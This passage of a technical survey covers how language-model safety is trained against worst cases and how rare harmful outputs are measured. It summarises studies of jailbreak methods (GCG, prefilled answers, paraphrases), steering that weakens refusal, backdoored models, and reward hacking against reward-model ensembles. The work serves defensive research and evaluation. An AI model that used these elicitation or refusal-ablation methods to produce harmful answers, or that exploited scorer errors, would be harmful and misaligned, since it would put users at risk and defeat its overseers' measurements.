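$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\mathcal{L}(\theta;x,\delta,y)\Big].$$

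By repeatedly altering a prompt to make a harmful answer more likely, an adversary may find a failure that ordinary batches would almost never contain. The search is usually approximate, so the model trains against the worst case the adversary found, which may not be the worst that exists.

*Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (2022) is an early application of worst-case training to language models, for situations in which even one catastrophic failure is too many. The researchers used completions that describe injuries as a stand-in for catastrophe and trained a classifier to filter them out of a text generator's output. People then looked for examples that would fool the classifier, first unaided and later with software that helped them rewrite text, while an automatic system paraphrased examples that had already worked. The researchers trained the classifier on these examples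 and repeated the process. They argue that such training encourages a model to avoid catastrophic failures if the attacks cover enough of the inputs that would cause them.

### Changes to hidden activations

Covering enough inputs takes a lot of computation because text is discrete. An algorithm can't change a word slightly in the direction that makes a model less safe, so it has to try many substitutions. It can make small changes to the model's hidden activations, which are the lists of numbers the model computes for each token in a prompt, and the gradient directly gives the changes to make.

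*Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues, 2024) trains a model against an adversary that changes its activations. Each training example consists of a prompt, a harmless completion $y$ and a harmful completion $\tilde y$. The adversary changes the activations at the prompt's tokens, usually in four layers spread evenly through the network, to make $\tilde y$ as probable as possible. A limit on the size of the change in each layer keeps the adversary from overwriting the prompt. With those changes in place, training makes $y$ more probable and $\tilde y$ less probable. To preserve the model's usefulness, the researchers also train on ordinary conversations or penalise drift from the original model on them.

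They compared ordinary refusal training with a version that also used adversaries in the hidden layers and in the embeddings, the numerical form in which tokens enter the network. The table gives results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct in percent. The benign requests resemble the harmful ones in style, so a model that refuses the benign ones is probably reacting to style. MMLU tests general knowledge.

| Measure | Original model | Refusal training | Refusal training with adversaries |
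|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers to direct requests | 8.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| … when another model rewrites the request | 8.9 | 14.3 | 3.3 |
| … when the attacker writes the start of the answer | 48.8 | 13.5 | 6.8 |
| … with an automatically optimised text (GCG) | 19.7 | 3.9 | 0.9 |
| … with GCG and many examples in the prompt | 16.5 | 3.3 | 0.0 |
| Compliance with benign requests | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.8 |
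| MMLU accuracy | 63.8 | 63.9 | 61.3 |

Refusal training eliminated harmful answers to direct requests but made the model more vulnerable to requests rewritten by another model. Adding the adversaries lowered the success rate of every attack that still worked. It also lowered the MMLU score by 2.6 points but caused very few needless refusals. On Llama-2-7B-chat, which was more cautious to begin with, compliance with benign requests fell from 97.6% to 96.2% with the adversaries and to 93.6% with refusal training alone, so the adversaries reduced needless refusals on that model.

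Adversarial training on harmful activations took nine times as many passes through the network as refusal training. R2D2, which searches for harmful text instead, took about 6,600 times as many as refusal training. On Llama-2, the activation method did at least as well as R2D2 on all but one measure of safety and usefulness.

The attack success rates may be too high. Sheshadri and colleagues checked by hand and found that, in some cases, most of the attacks their automatic grader had marked as successful had probably failed. But they did get a harmful answer from the finished Llama-3 model by presenting the request as part of a school history lesson. The limit on the adversary's changes was a hyperparameter, and some harmful prompts may fall outside it. The search can also find activations that no real prompt would produce, and the model then learns to resist an attack that could not happen.

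Another experiment by Sheshadri and colleagues shows how searching differs from reweighting. They used five models with backdoors, which other researchers had trained to give harmful answers only when a prompt contained a secret trigger. If no training prompt contains the trigger, a tail objective has no backdoor failures to upweight. They trained the models on ordinary preference data with DPO, with and without an adversary in the hidden layers, and scored the answers with a reward model that gives higher scores to safer text. For one model, the average score on prompts with the trigger was −12.9 before training, −8.7 after DPO and 2.7 after DPO with the adversary. Without the trigger, the two trained versions scored almost the same, at 4.4 and 4.3. The adversary helped with all five backdoors, although the score for one rose only to about zero. The researchers didn't need to know the trigger,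 but they needed examples of the kind of harm it caused.

They also tested unlearning on dangerous knowledge, which BalDRO's experiments did not cover. Zephyr-7B, a small open model, answered 62.5% of multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology correctly. Unlearning by gradient ascent lowered this to 37.4%, and adding an adversary lowered it to 26.9%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. But the knowledge was easy to restore. After at most 20 training steps on the same two passages from the forget set, the model unlearned without the adversary scored 63.0%, and the model unlearned with it scored 55.4%.

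### Changes to the model's weights

An adversary can also alter the model's own parameters. Preference tuning may reach a point where the loss is low but rises steeply in some directions. Yang, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Robustness for LLM Safety Alignment via Selective Geometry Control*, argue that such a model is fragile when prompts differ from the training data or preference labels are wrong. Their method, ShaPO, minimises the highest loss within a small distance $\rho$ of the current parameters:

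$$\min_\theta\;\max_{\|\epsilon_S\|\le\rho}\;\mathcal{L}(\theta+\epsilon_S).$$

The change $\epsilon_S$ affects only the parameters $S$ that matter most for safety. The method finds them by training a simple classifier to distinguish safe from unsafe responses using the model's final-layer activations, then selecting the 1% of neurons whose output is most closely aligned with that distinction. In the reported measurements, changes to fewer than 0.5% of neurons accounted for more than 80% of the worst-case increase in loss.

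At every fifth training step, the algorithm moves the selected parameters a distance $\rho$ in the direction that raises the loss fastest. It computes the gradient there and applies the resulting update to the original parameters. If the loss has a curvature of 100 along some direction at a minimum, a move of 0.1 raises it by $\tfrac12\times100\times0.1^2=0.5$, but with a curvature of 10 the same move raises it by only 0.05. Training this way therefore favors flatter regions.

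Yang and colleagues tuned LLaMA-3-8B on safety preferences and tested it on four other safety benchmarks, using two automatic judges. On average, 46.3% of the original model's responses were unsafe, compared with 22.9% after DPO and 0.7% after the best version of ShaPO. But that version builds on Dr. DPO, which reached 2.1% without any change to the weights, and it also uses a separate reward model to set the preference targets. The next table separates these effects, using one judge's average unsafe rate across the four benchmarks.

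| Training objective | Without weight adversary | With weight adversary |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 28.78% | 26.31% |
| DPO with reward-model targets | 17.33% | 15.98% |
| Dr. DPO with reward-model targets | 2.25% | 1.30% |

The weight adversary lowered the unsafe rate by a relative 8 to 9% with DPO and 42% with Dr. DPO. Most of the overall reduction came from replacing DPO with Dr. DPO, which shifts weight in the opposite direction from worst-group training.

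These rates also come from only the most probable response to each prompt. A harmful reply that appears in 1 in 100 samples would usually not show up in such a test, but someone who sent the same prompt 25 times would have a 22% chance of seeing it. The HarmBench rates differ in steps of half a percentage point, which suggests about 200 prompts, so ShaPO's 0.5% probably represents one unsafe response.

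Training LLaMA-3-8B took 46 minutes with DPO and 89 or 99 minutes with the two versions of ShaPO. ShaPO's effect on needless refusals is less clear. Yang and colleagues mainly report unsafe-response rates and a win rate that also measures safety, so a model that refused every request could score very well. Checking for needless refusals would require testing the models on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, as Sheshadri and colleagues did.

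## Measuring whether rare harm became rarer

On HarmBench's roughly 200 prompts, the best version of ShaPO probably gave one unsafe response. A test of that size can't detect a failure that occurs once in 10,000 responses, let alone show that training has made it rarer.

If a model fails with probability $p$ on each response, independently of the others, the probability of seeing no failure in $n$ responses is $(1-p)^n$. To show with 95% confidence that $p$ is below 1 in 10,000, the test must be long enough that a model with exactly that rate would pass only 5% of the time. Solving $0.9999^n=0.05$ gives about 30,000 responses with no failures. As a rule of thumb, the number is 3 divided by the rate. With one failure, the same conclusion requires about 47,000 responses. Even a model that fails once in 20,000 responses, half the permitted rate, would not pass 78% of tests with 30,000 responses,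 because it would show at least one failure.

Comparing two models takes even more data. Suppose ordinary training leaves a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 and tail training halves it. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 470,000 responses from each model. They would expect about 47 failures from the first model and 24 from the second.

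The tests of tail-trained models were much smaller. Zhang and colleagues used 83 prompts to measure harmlessness. Even if a model responds safely to all 83, its failure rate could still be as high as 3.5%, and with 200 safe responses it could be as high as 1.5%. RAD's CVaR version gave unsafe responses to 3% of its test prompts, compared with 7% for Safe RLHF, and fewer than 500 responses per model are enough to detect a gap of that size. But a failure rate of 3% is 300 times as high as 1 in 10,000. Larger tests are possible, at least for short texts. The original RealToxicityPrompts evaluation used about 2.5 million continuations per model.

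The 30,000 responses must also be independent, and responses to the same prompt are not. If a model fails on one prompt in 1,000 and always fails on that one, a test with 100 responses to each of 300 prompts has 30,000 responses but a 74% chance of missing the failure. A test with one response to each of 30,000 prompts estimates the average failure rate well but gives very little information about any single prompt.

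### Sampling from a less safe copy of the model

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) examines how often a model gives a harmful answer when someone repeats the same request. The researchers took 313 plainly harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a safety benchmark, and sampled 10,000 answers to each from five open models. They did not disguise the requests or add text meant to defeat the models' safety training. A separate judge model scored each answer from 0 to 1, and answers scoring 0.75 or higher counted as harmful. The table compares the result with a single test of each model's most probable answer.

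| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one test | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Tests that sample each request too few times can rank models wrongly. Llama-3.1-8B at first gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B, but to more after about 1,000 samples per request.

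Sampling 10,000 answers to every request is expensive, so Angell and colleagues use importance sampling, a standard method for estimating the probability of rare events. They sample from an altered, less safe copy of the model and then correct for the alteration. Let $p(y|x)$ be the probability that the original model gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, $q(y|x)$ the probability under the altered model, and $h(y)$ equal to 1 if the judge calls the answer harmful and 0 otherwise. With $k$ samples from the altered model, the estimate is

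$$\hat P(\text{harm}\mid x)=\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{p(y_i|x)}{q(y_i|x)}\,h(y_i).$$

Each answer is weighted by $p/q$, its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. If the altered model is 1,000 times as likely as the original to write a harmful answer, that answer counts for a thousandth. Greenberg and colleagues used the same correction when they oversampled dangerous driving conditions. The estimate is correct on average if the altered model can produce every harmful answer that the original can.

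Suppose the original model gives a harmful answer with probability 0.0001 and the altered model with probability 0.2. In 500 samples from the altered model, about 100 are harmful, and their average weight is 0.0001/0.2 = 0.0005. The estimate is $100\times0.0005/500=0.0001$. 500 samples from the original model would contain no harmful answer 95% of the time. If all the harmful answers had the same weight, the estimate from the altered model would have a standard error of about 9%. Reaching the same precision by sampling from the original model would take 1.25 million answers.

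In practice, the weights vary, and a few answers with very large weights can dominate the sum. For example, half of the original model's harmful answers might begin with a disclaimer, while the altered model almost never writes one. Most runs would then miss these answers and underestimate the true probability by half, while an occasional run would include one and greatly overestimate it. The altered model therefore has to give much the same kinds of harmful answers as the original.

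Angell and colleagues build the altered model by steering. They average the model's internal activations over harmful prompts and over harmless ones, and take the difference as the direction that represents refusal. While the model writes, they subtract part of its activation along that direction, which makes refusals less likely. Two further adjustments keep the copy close to the original:

- The altered model writes only the first few tokens and the original model writes the rest. The later tokens then have the same probability under both procedures, so they don't affect the weight.
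- At each step, the next-token probabilities are a blend of the two models'. If the original contributes a tenth of the blend, no token can multiply the weight by more than ten.

An automatic search chooses the steering strength, the switching point and the blend. It uses the cross-entropy method, as Greenberg and colleagues' sampler did, and needs only a tenth of the requests.

The researchers checked their estimates against the rates in 10,000 ordinary samples. Most of the estimates were close to those rates, and importance sampling needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The method could estimate probabilities of around 0.0001 from 500 samples. The researchers also estimated rates of flattery and of invented facts, using 20 harmless but leading questions for each. Importance sampling had a larger advantage for flattery, which was rarer than invented facts.

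This check can't confirm the smallest estimates. If the true probability of a harmful answer to a request is 0.0001, 10,000 ordinary samples contain one harmful answer on average, but 37% of the time they contain none. The researchers excluded requests from the comparison when the samples contained no harmful answers. One of their estimates for Phi-4 is $5\times10^{-12}$, which is too small to verify with any feasible amount of ordinary sampling.

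Small changes in wording can make a harmful answer much more likely. Angell and colleagues had another model, Grok-3, rewrite 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective at eliciting harm. Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful answer was about one in a million for a request for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, but 19% for a rewrite that asked how to spread xenophobic beliefs "most potently". The highest of 25 estimates tends to be an overestimate, so the researchers also tested the worst rewrites of 100 requests by drawing 100 ordinary samples for each. The share of requests that produced a harmful answer rose from 11% to 61% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 17% to 64% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 5% to 31% for Phi-4. A tail-trained model could therefore look much safer on a benchmark's exact wording and still give harmful answers to paraphrases.

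Estimates for many requests can also predict the worst case among new ones. If $F(t)$ is the share of requests whose probability of harm is at most $t$, the chance that at least one of $n$ new requests has a probability above $t$ is $1-F(t)^n$. For example, if one request in 1,000 has a probability of harm above 10%, the chance of meeting such a request among 1,000 new ones is 63%. The predictions were accurate when the researchers estimated $F$ from 30% of the rewrites and tested it on the rest. The test was easy because a random split puts rewrites of the same request in both sets.

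All five models were standard releases without tail or worst-group training. Applying the method to a tail-trained model would be fairly simple for anyone with access to its parameters. Researchers could draw one set of answers from a single altered model and weight it twice, once using the ordinarily trained model's probabilities and once using the tail-trained model's. Both estimates would come from the same harmful answers, which would remove some of the noise from the comparison. The weights would be reliable only if the altered model covered the typical failures of both trained models.

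### Estimating tails without access to the model's parameters

Importance sampling needs the original model's parameters, which companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish for their leading models. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati et al., 2026) describes RareTrap, which needs only the model's responses. RareTrap also varies the prompt instead of sampling many answers to the same one, so it estimates how often prompts from a stated distribution lead to extreme behavior.

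The method first defines that distribution. It draws a list of 200 random numbers from a normal distribution and converts it into a prompt of 40 tokens, using the numerical representations of tokens in a small, separate model. The same list always gives the same prompt, and a small change to the numbers changes few tokens or none. The algorithm then searches for rare behavior in stages:

1. It sends 1,000 random prompts to the model and measures how severe each response is.
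2. It keeps the most severe tenth and sets a threshold at the edge of that group.
3. It makes small random changes to the prompts it kept, accepting a change only if the response stays above the threshold, until it has 1,000 prompts again.
4. It repeats the second and third steps until many of the responses reach the target severity.

Each completed stage multiplies the estimated probability by 0.1. In one test, the target was a response of at least 6,000 tokens from Claude Sonnet 4.6. The successive thresholds were 492, 1,022 and 2,243 tokens, and 23.3% of the final set reached 6,000. The estimate is $0.1\times0.1\times0.1\times0.233=0.000233$. This estimate required 3,700 responses, and the same number of ordinary samples would have contained fewer than one response of that length on average.

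Eshra and colleagues tested RareTrap on ten open models, plus Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The minimum of 200 responses they report applies only to behavior that occurs on at least a tenth of prompts, which the method simply counts. Rarer behavior took between 1,900 and 3,700 responses. In all four cases where they compared RareTrap with ordinary sampling, its average estimate over five runs fell within the 95% confidence interval from ordinary sampling. They claim accuracy only for the range of probabilities that these comparisons cover.

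The probabilities depend heavily on the prompts. Using a different small model to generate the prompts changed some estimates by a factor of up to 100. With one set of prompts, the chance of a response of 20,000 tokens or more ranged from 0.03% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 100% for Phi-4-reasoning. The prompts are strings of tokens that few people would type, and Anthropic's safety filter blocked 73% of them in the Claude test. Eshra and colleagues therefore present the results as a way to compare models under the same conditions, not as failure rates in ordinary use.

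RareTrap has measured only excessive length and repetition so far. Harmful content would be harder to measure because the search needs a score that rises gradually towards the target. If a judge returns only "safe" or "unsafe" and the first 1,000 responses are all safe, they all tie, and the algorithm can't identify the most severe tenth to keep. Ties also cause Greenberg and colleagues' tail barrier, where identical worst returns stopped the policy from learning. Eshra and colleagues acknowledge that ties can bias their estimates.

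None of their models had tail or worst-group training either, but they suggest an experiment that would test it. Developers could train on the prompts the search finds, then estimate the same probability again to see whether it has fallen.

### When the tail consists of scoring errors

Both methods rely on an automatic judge, and a judge's errors matter more as the harm becomes rarer. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 responses and the judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000. The measured rate is then about 11 in 10,000, and about 10 of those 11 are false alarms. If training halves the true rate, the measured rate falls only to about 10.5 in 10,000. With repeated sampling, a judge that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000 would report at least one harmful answer for 63% of requests after 10,000 samples per request, even if the model refused every time.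 StrongREJECT's judge must make this mistake less often on Olmo-3-7B's answers, because it reported a harmful answer for only 17.9% of requests. But its errors may account for some of the higher figures for other models.

As training reduces real harm, false alarms make up a larger share of the responses a classifier flags. For example, if a classifier catches 90% of toxic responses and wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless ones, and 1,000 of 10,000 responses are toxic, it flags 900 toxic responses and 45 harmless ones, so 95% of the flagged responses are toxic. If training lowers the number of toxic responses to ten, it flags nine of them and about 50 harmless ones, so only 15% of the flagged responses are toxic. A tail objective applied at that point would mostly teach the model to avoid harmless responses that the classifier wrongly flags.

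Welbl, Glaese and colleagues found this pattern in an early study, *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021). They tried to make a 1.4-billion-parameter model less toxic by removing toxic documents from its training data, rejecting toxic outputs and steering the model as it wrote. With the strongest combinations, the chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 fell from 44% to 1% on non-toxic prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, according to the Perspective API. The researchers then had at least three people rate each sample from each version. They deliberately included many texts with high toxicity scores and corrected for this in the averages.

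The human ratings confirmed that the methods reduced toxicity overall. But after strong detoxification, the raters judged most of the continuations that still scored above 0.75 to be non-toxic. Many of these false positives mentioned identity groups. For the model trained on the most strictly filtered data, 30.2% of the continuations with scores above 0.5 contained the word "gay". Welbl and colleagues concluded that lowering the automatic scores further might not reduce toxicity.

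The scores also gave a misleading comparison between dialects. With tweets as prompts, the filtered model produced at least one continuation scored as toxic for 22% of those in African American English and 14% of those in a dialect closer to that of white Americans. Human raters judged 2% and 4% of the continuations toxic, respectively, a difference within the margin of error. A worst-group objective based on the automatic scores would have put extra weight on African American English to correct a gap that the raters did not find.

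Welbl and colleagues point out that a Perspective score estimates the probability that a text is toxic, so 0.7 means more confidence than 0.5, not worse abuse. The CVaR of such a score is the classifier's average confidence within the tail. An obvious but mild insult can score higher than a subtle and vicious one.

These errors are all false alarms, which people can find by checking the flagged texts. Missed harm is much harder to find. If the scorer rates a harmful response as safe, it never enters the tail, so it gets no special attention in training or evaluation. To show that such misses occur in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of the responses rated safe, people would have to read about 30,000 of them.

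### Taking the lowest score from several reward models

One way to guard against a scorer's mistakes is to use several scorers. When a policy exploits the errors of a single reward model, the measured reward can keep rising while the real quality of the responses falls, a problem known as overoptimisation. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models and gave each response the lowest of the five rewards:

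$$R(x,y)=\min_{i}R_i(x,y).$$

Coste and colleagues score each response by the lowest reward that any of several reward models gives it, which they call worst-case optimisation. The worst case is taken across reward models, whereas CVaR is computed over the worst outputs, so a developer could use both. Suppose five reward models give a poor response 1.0, 1.2, 0.9, 1.1 and, by mistake, 5.8, and all give a better response 1.5. Averaging favours the poor response, 2.0 to 1.5, but taking the minimum favours the better one, 1.5 to 0.9. Coste and colleagues also tried subtracting a multiple of the variance from the average, which penalises responses on which the models disagree.

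They trained the five models on the same data with different random seeds. A larger reward model, with 7 billion parameters, labelled the training data and measured final quality in place of human judges. In one version, they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among annotators. With best-of-$n$ sampling, which generates $n$ responses and returns the one with the highest reward, neither the minimum nor the variance penalty led to overoptimisation, even with 12,500 responses per prompt. The plain average led to overoptimisation when labels were noisy. Compared with single reward models, the ensemble methods raised final quality by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones.

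With PPO, taking the minimum reduced overoptimisation but did not stop it. Adding a weak KL penalty (coefficient 0.01) prevented it with no notable loss of quality. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2 to prevent overoptimisation, which lowered quality considerably.

Later work has been less favorable. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) used human preference data and trained 25 reward models for each task and model size, fine-tuning each of five separately pretrained models five times. Reward models from different pretraining runs had almost the same accuracy on ordinary test data, but they disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 responses was best. Ensembles of these models worked better than ensembles whose members shared a pretraining run, like those of Coste and colleagues, and both kinds beat a single reward model.

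But no ensemble removed the problem, because its members all shared some errors. Summaries became too short when the researchers tuned for factual accuracy and too long when they tuned for quality, and assistants overused formulaic layouts. Eisenstein and colleagues also found that the minimum did worse than the average, the median or the average minus the standard deviation. The minimum, like MaxMin-RLHF, requires rewards with a common zero point, so they added a term to the training loss to fix one for each prompt.

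Researchers still disagree about whether to use the minimum reward across an ensemble. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) recommends the minimum over the average, and saves computation by giving the ensemble one shared network with a separate final layer for each member. Members that share a network probably also share more errors. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) applies the minimum to DPO. The method tunes several policies, computes a reward from each one's probabilities, subtracts a baseline for each prompt and takes the lowest result.

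Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, explain mathematically why shared errors are so persistent. If $J$ judges have errors with variance $\sigma^2$ and an average correlation of $\rho$, the error of their average score has the variance

$$\sigma^2\left(\frac1J+\frac{J-1}{J}\,\rho\right).$$

If each judge's error has variance $\sigma^2$, the average of five independent judges has error variance $0.2\sigma^2$. If the judges' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the variance is $0.6\sigma^2$ with five judges and still $0.51\sigma^2$ with 50. Searching among many responses then amplifies the remaining error. If the errors are normally distributed and the average's error has variance $v$, the best-scoring of $K$ responses is overrated on average by at most $\sqrt{2v\log K}$, apart from any constant offset for the prompt. For the five correlated judges, this limit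 is $1.7\sigma$ with ten responses and $2.9\sigma$ with 1,000. By symmetry, the same limit applies to how much the worst-scoring response is underrated on average. The result covers averages and other fixed weightings of the judges' scores, but not their minimum.

Comparing the judges' scores cannot reveal an error that all the judges share. If every judge overrates flattering answers by two points, the scores are the same as if those answers were two points better. Afrin and Shihab prove that no analysis of the scores alone can distinguish the two cases. Telling them apart requires an outside measure of quality, such as human ratings. If that measure is noisy, its noise looks like another error shared by all the judges, so Afrin and Shihab recommend using two outside measures whose errors are unrelated.

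Worst-case optimisation also helps only with missed harms, and it makes false alarms more common. The lowest reward corresponds to the highest harm score, so a single scorer is enough to catch a dangerous response or to wrongly penalise a harmless one. If five scorers each wrongly flag 1% of harmless responses, independently of one another, the ensemble flags 4.9% of them. Worst-case optimisation would therefore worsen the problem that Welbl and colleagues found.

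### Calibrating machine scores against human ratings

Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment*, accept that machine scores are unreliable and use human ratings to decide how far to trust them. Their method sets a cutoff $\lambda$ and allows only responses with a machine harm score below it, without changing the model's parameters. The cutoff must be low enough to keep the CVaR of the human harm ratings within a limit $\tau$.

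To find the cutoff, the developer needs a set of $n$ prompts with several responses each, all of them rated by people. For each possible cutoff, the algorithm looks at the responses that would pass and records the worst human rating among them for each prompt. If none would pass, the model declines to answer and the harm counts as zero. Raising the cutoff lets more responses through, so the recorded harm can only rise. The algorithm then estimates the CVaR over prompts, adds a margin for sampling error, and picks the highest cutoff for which this total, and the total at every lower cutoff, stays within the limit:

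$$\hat\lambda=\max\Big\{\lambda:\;\widehat{\mathrm{CVaR}}_\alpha(\lambda')+z_{1-\delta}\,\frac{\hat\sigma(\lambda')}{\sqrt n}\le\tau\;\text{ for all }\lambda'\le\lambda\Big\}.$$

Here $\hat\sigma/\sqrt n$ is the standard error of the estimate, $\delta$ is the accepted probability of exceeding the limit, and $z_{1-\delta}$ is 1.645 for $\delta=0.05$. Suppose the limit is 0.25, the standard error is 0.01, and the worst tenth of prompts has an average rating of 0.22 at a cutoff of 0.3. The total is about 0.236, so the cutoff is acceptable. If raising the cutoff to 0.4 gives an average of 0.245, the new cutoff is too high because the total, about 0.261, exceeds the limit.

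With a large enough set of rated prompts, the CVaR of the human ratings stays within the limit with probability at least $1-\delta$, however poor the machine scores are. If the scores have little to do with human judgment, the cutoff has to be very low, and the model needs many attempts to produce a passing response, or declines more often. The paper's introduction describes a guarantee for finite samples, but the main theorem holds only as the number of rated prompts approaches infinity. Two more cautious versions of the margin are valid for finite samples. The theorem also assumes that new prompts come from the same distribution as the rated ones, so it doesn't cover an attacker who writes unusual prompts.

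The theorem covers a choice among a fixed set of candidate responses, with a refusal if none passes. To save computation, Chen and colleagues propose sampling until a response passes, which the theorem does not cover. On a difficult prompt, this could eventually produce an answer where the calibration was based on a refusal.

The experiment used Llama 2 7B and 10,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, with 60% of the prompts used to set the cutoff and the rest to check it. Detoxify, a toxicity classifier, supplied the "human" scores in place of human raters, and versions of it retrained on biased data supplied the machine scores. At risk levels of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.1, the CVaR on the remaining prompts stayed within the limit. The model also needed fewer attempts when the machine scores agreed better with the "human" ones. These results show that the calibration works when two classifiers disagree,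 but the experiment didn't test it with the inconsistency of real raters.

The risk levels are also too high for rare harm. With ratings between 0 and 1, a CVaR of 0.25 at $\alpha=0.1$ allows responses with the maximum rating on 2.5% of prompts if the rest of the tail is harmless. A limit on the worst 1 in 10,000 would be more useful, but the 6,000 prompts used to set the cutoff would contain less than one such case on average.
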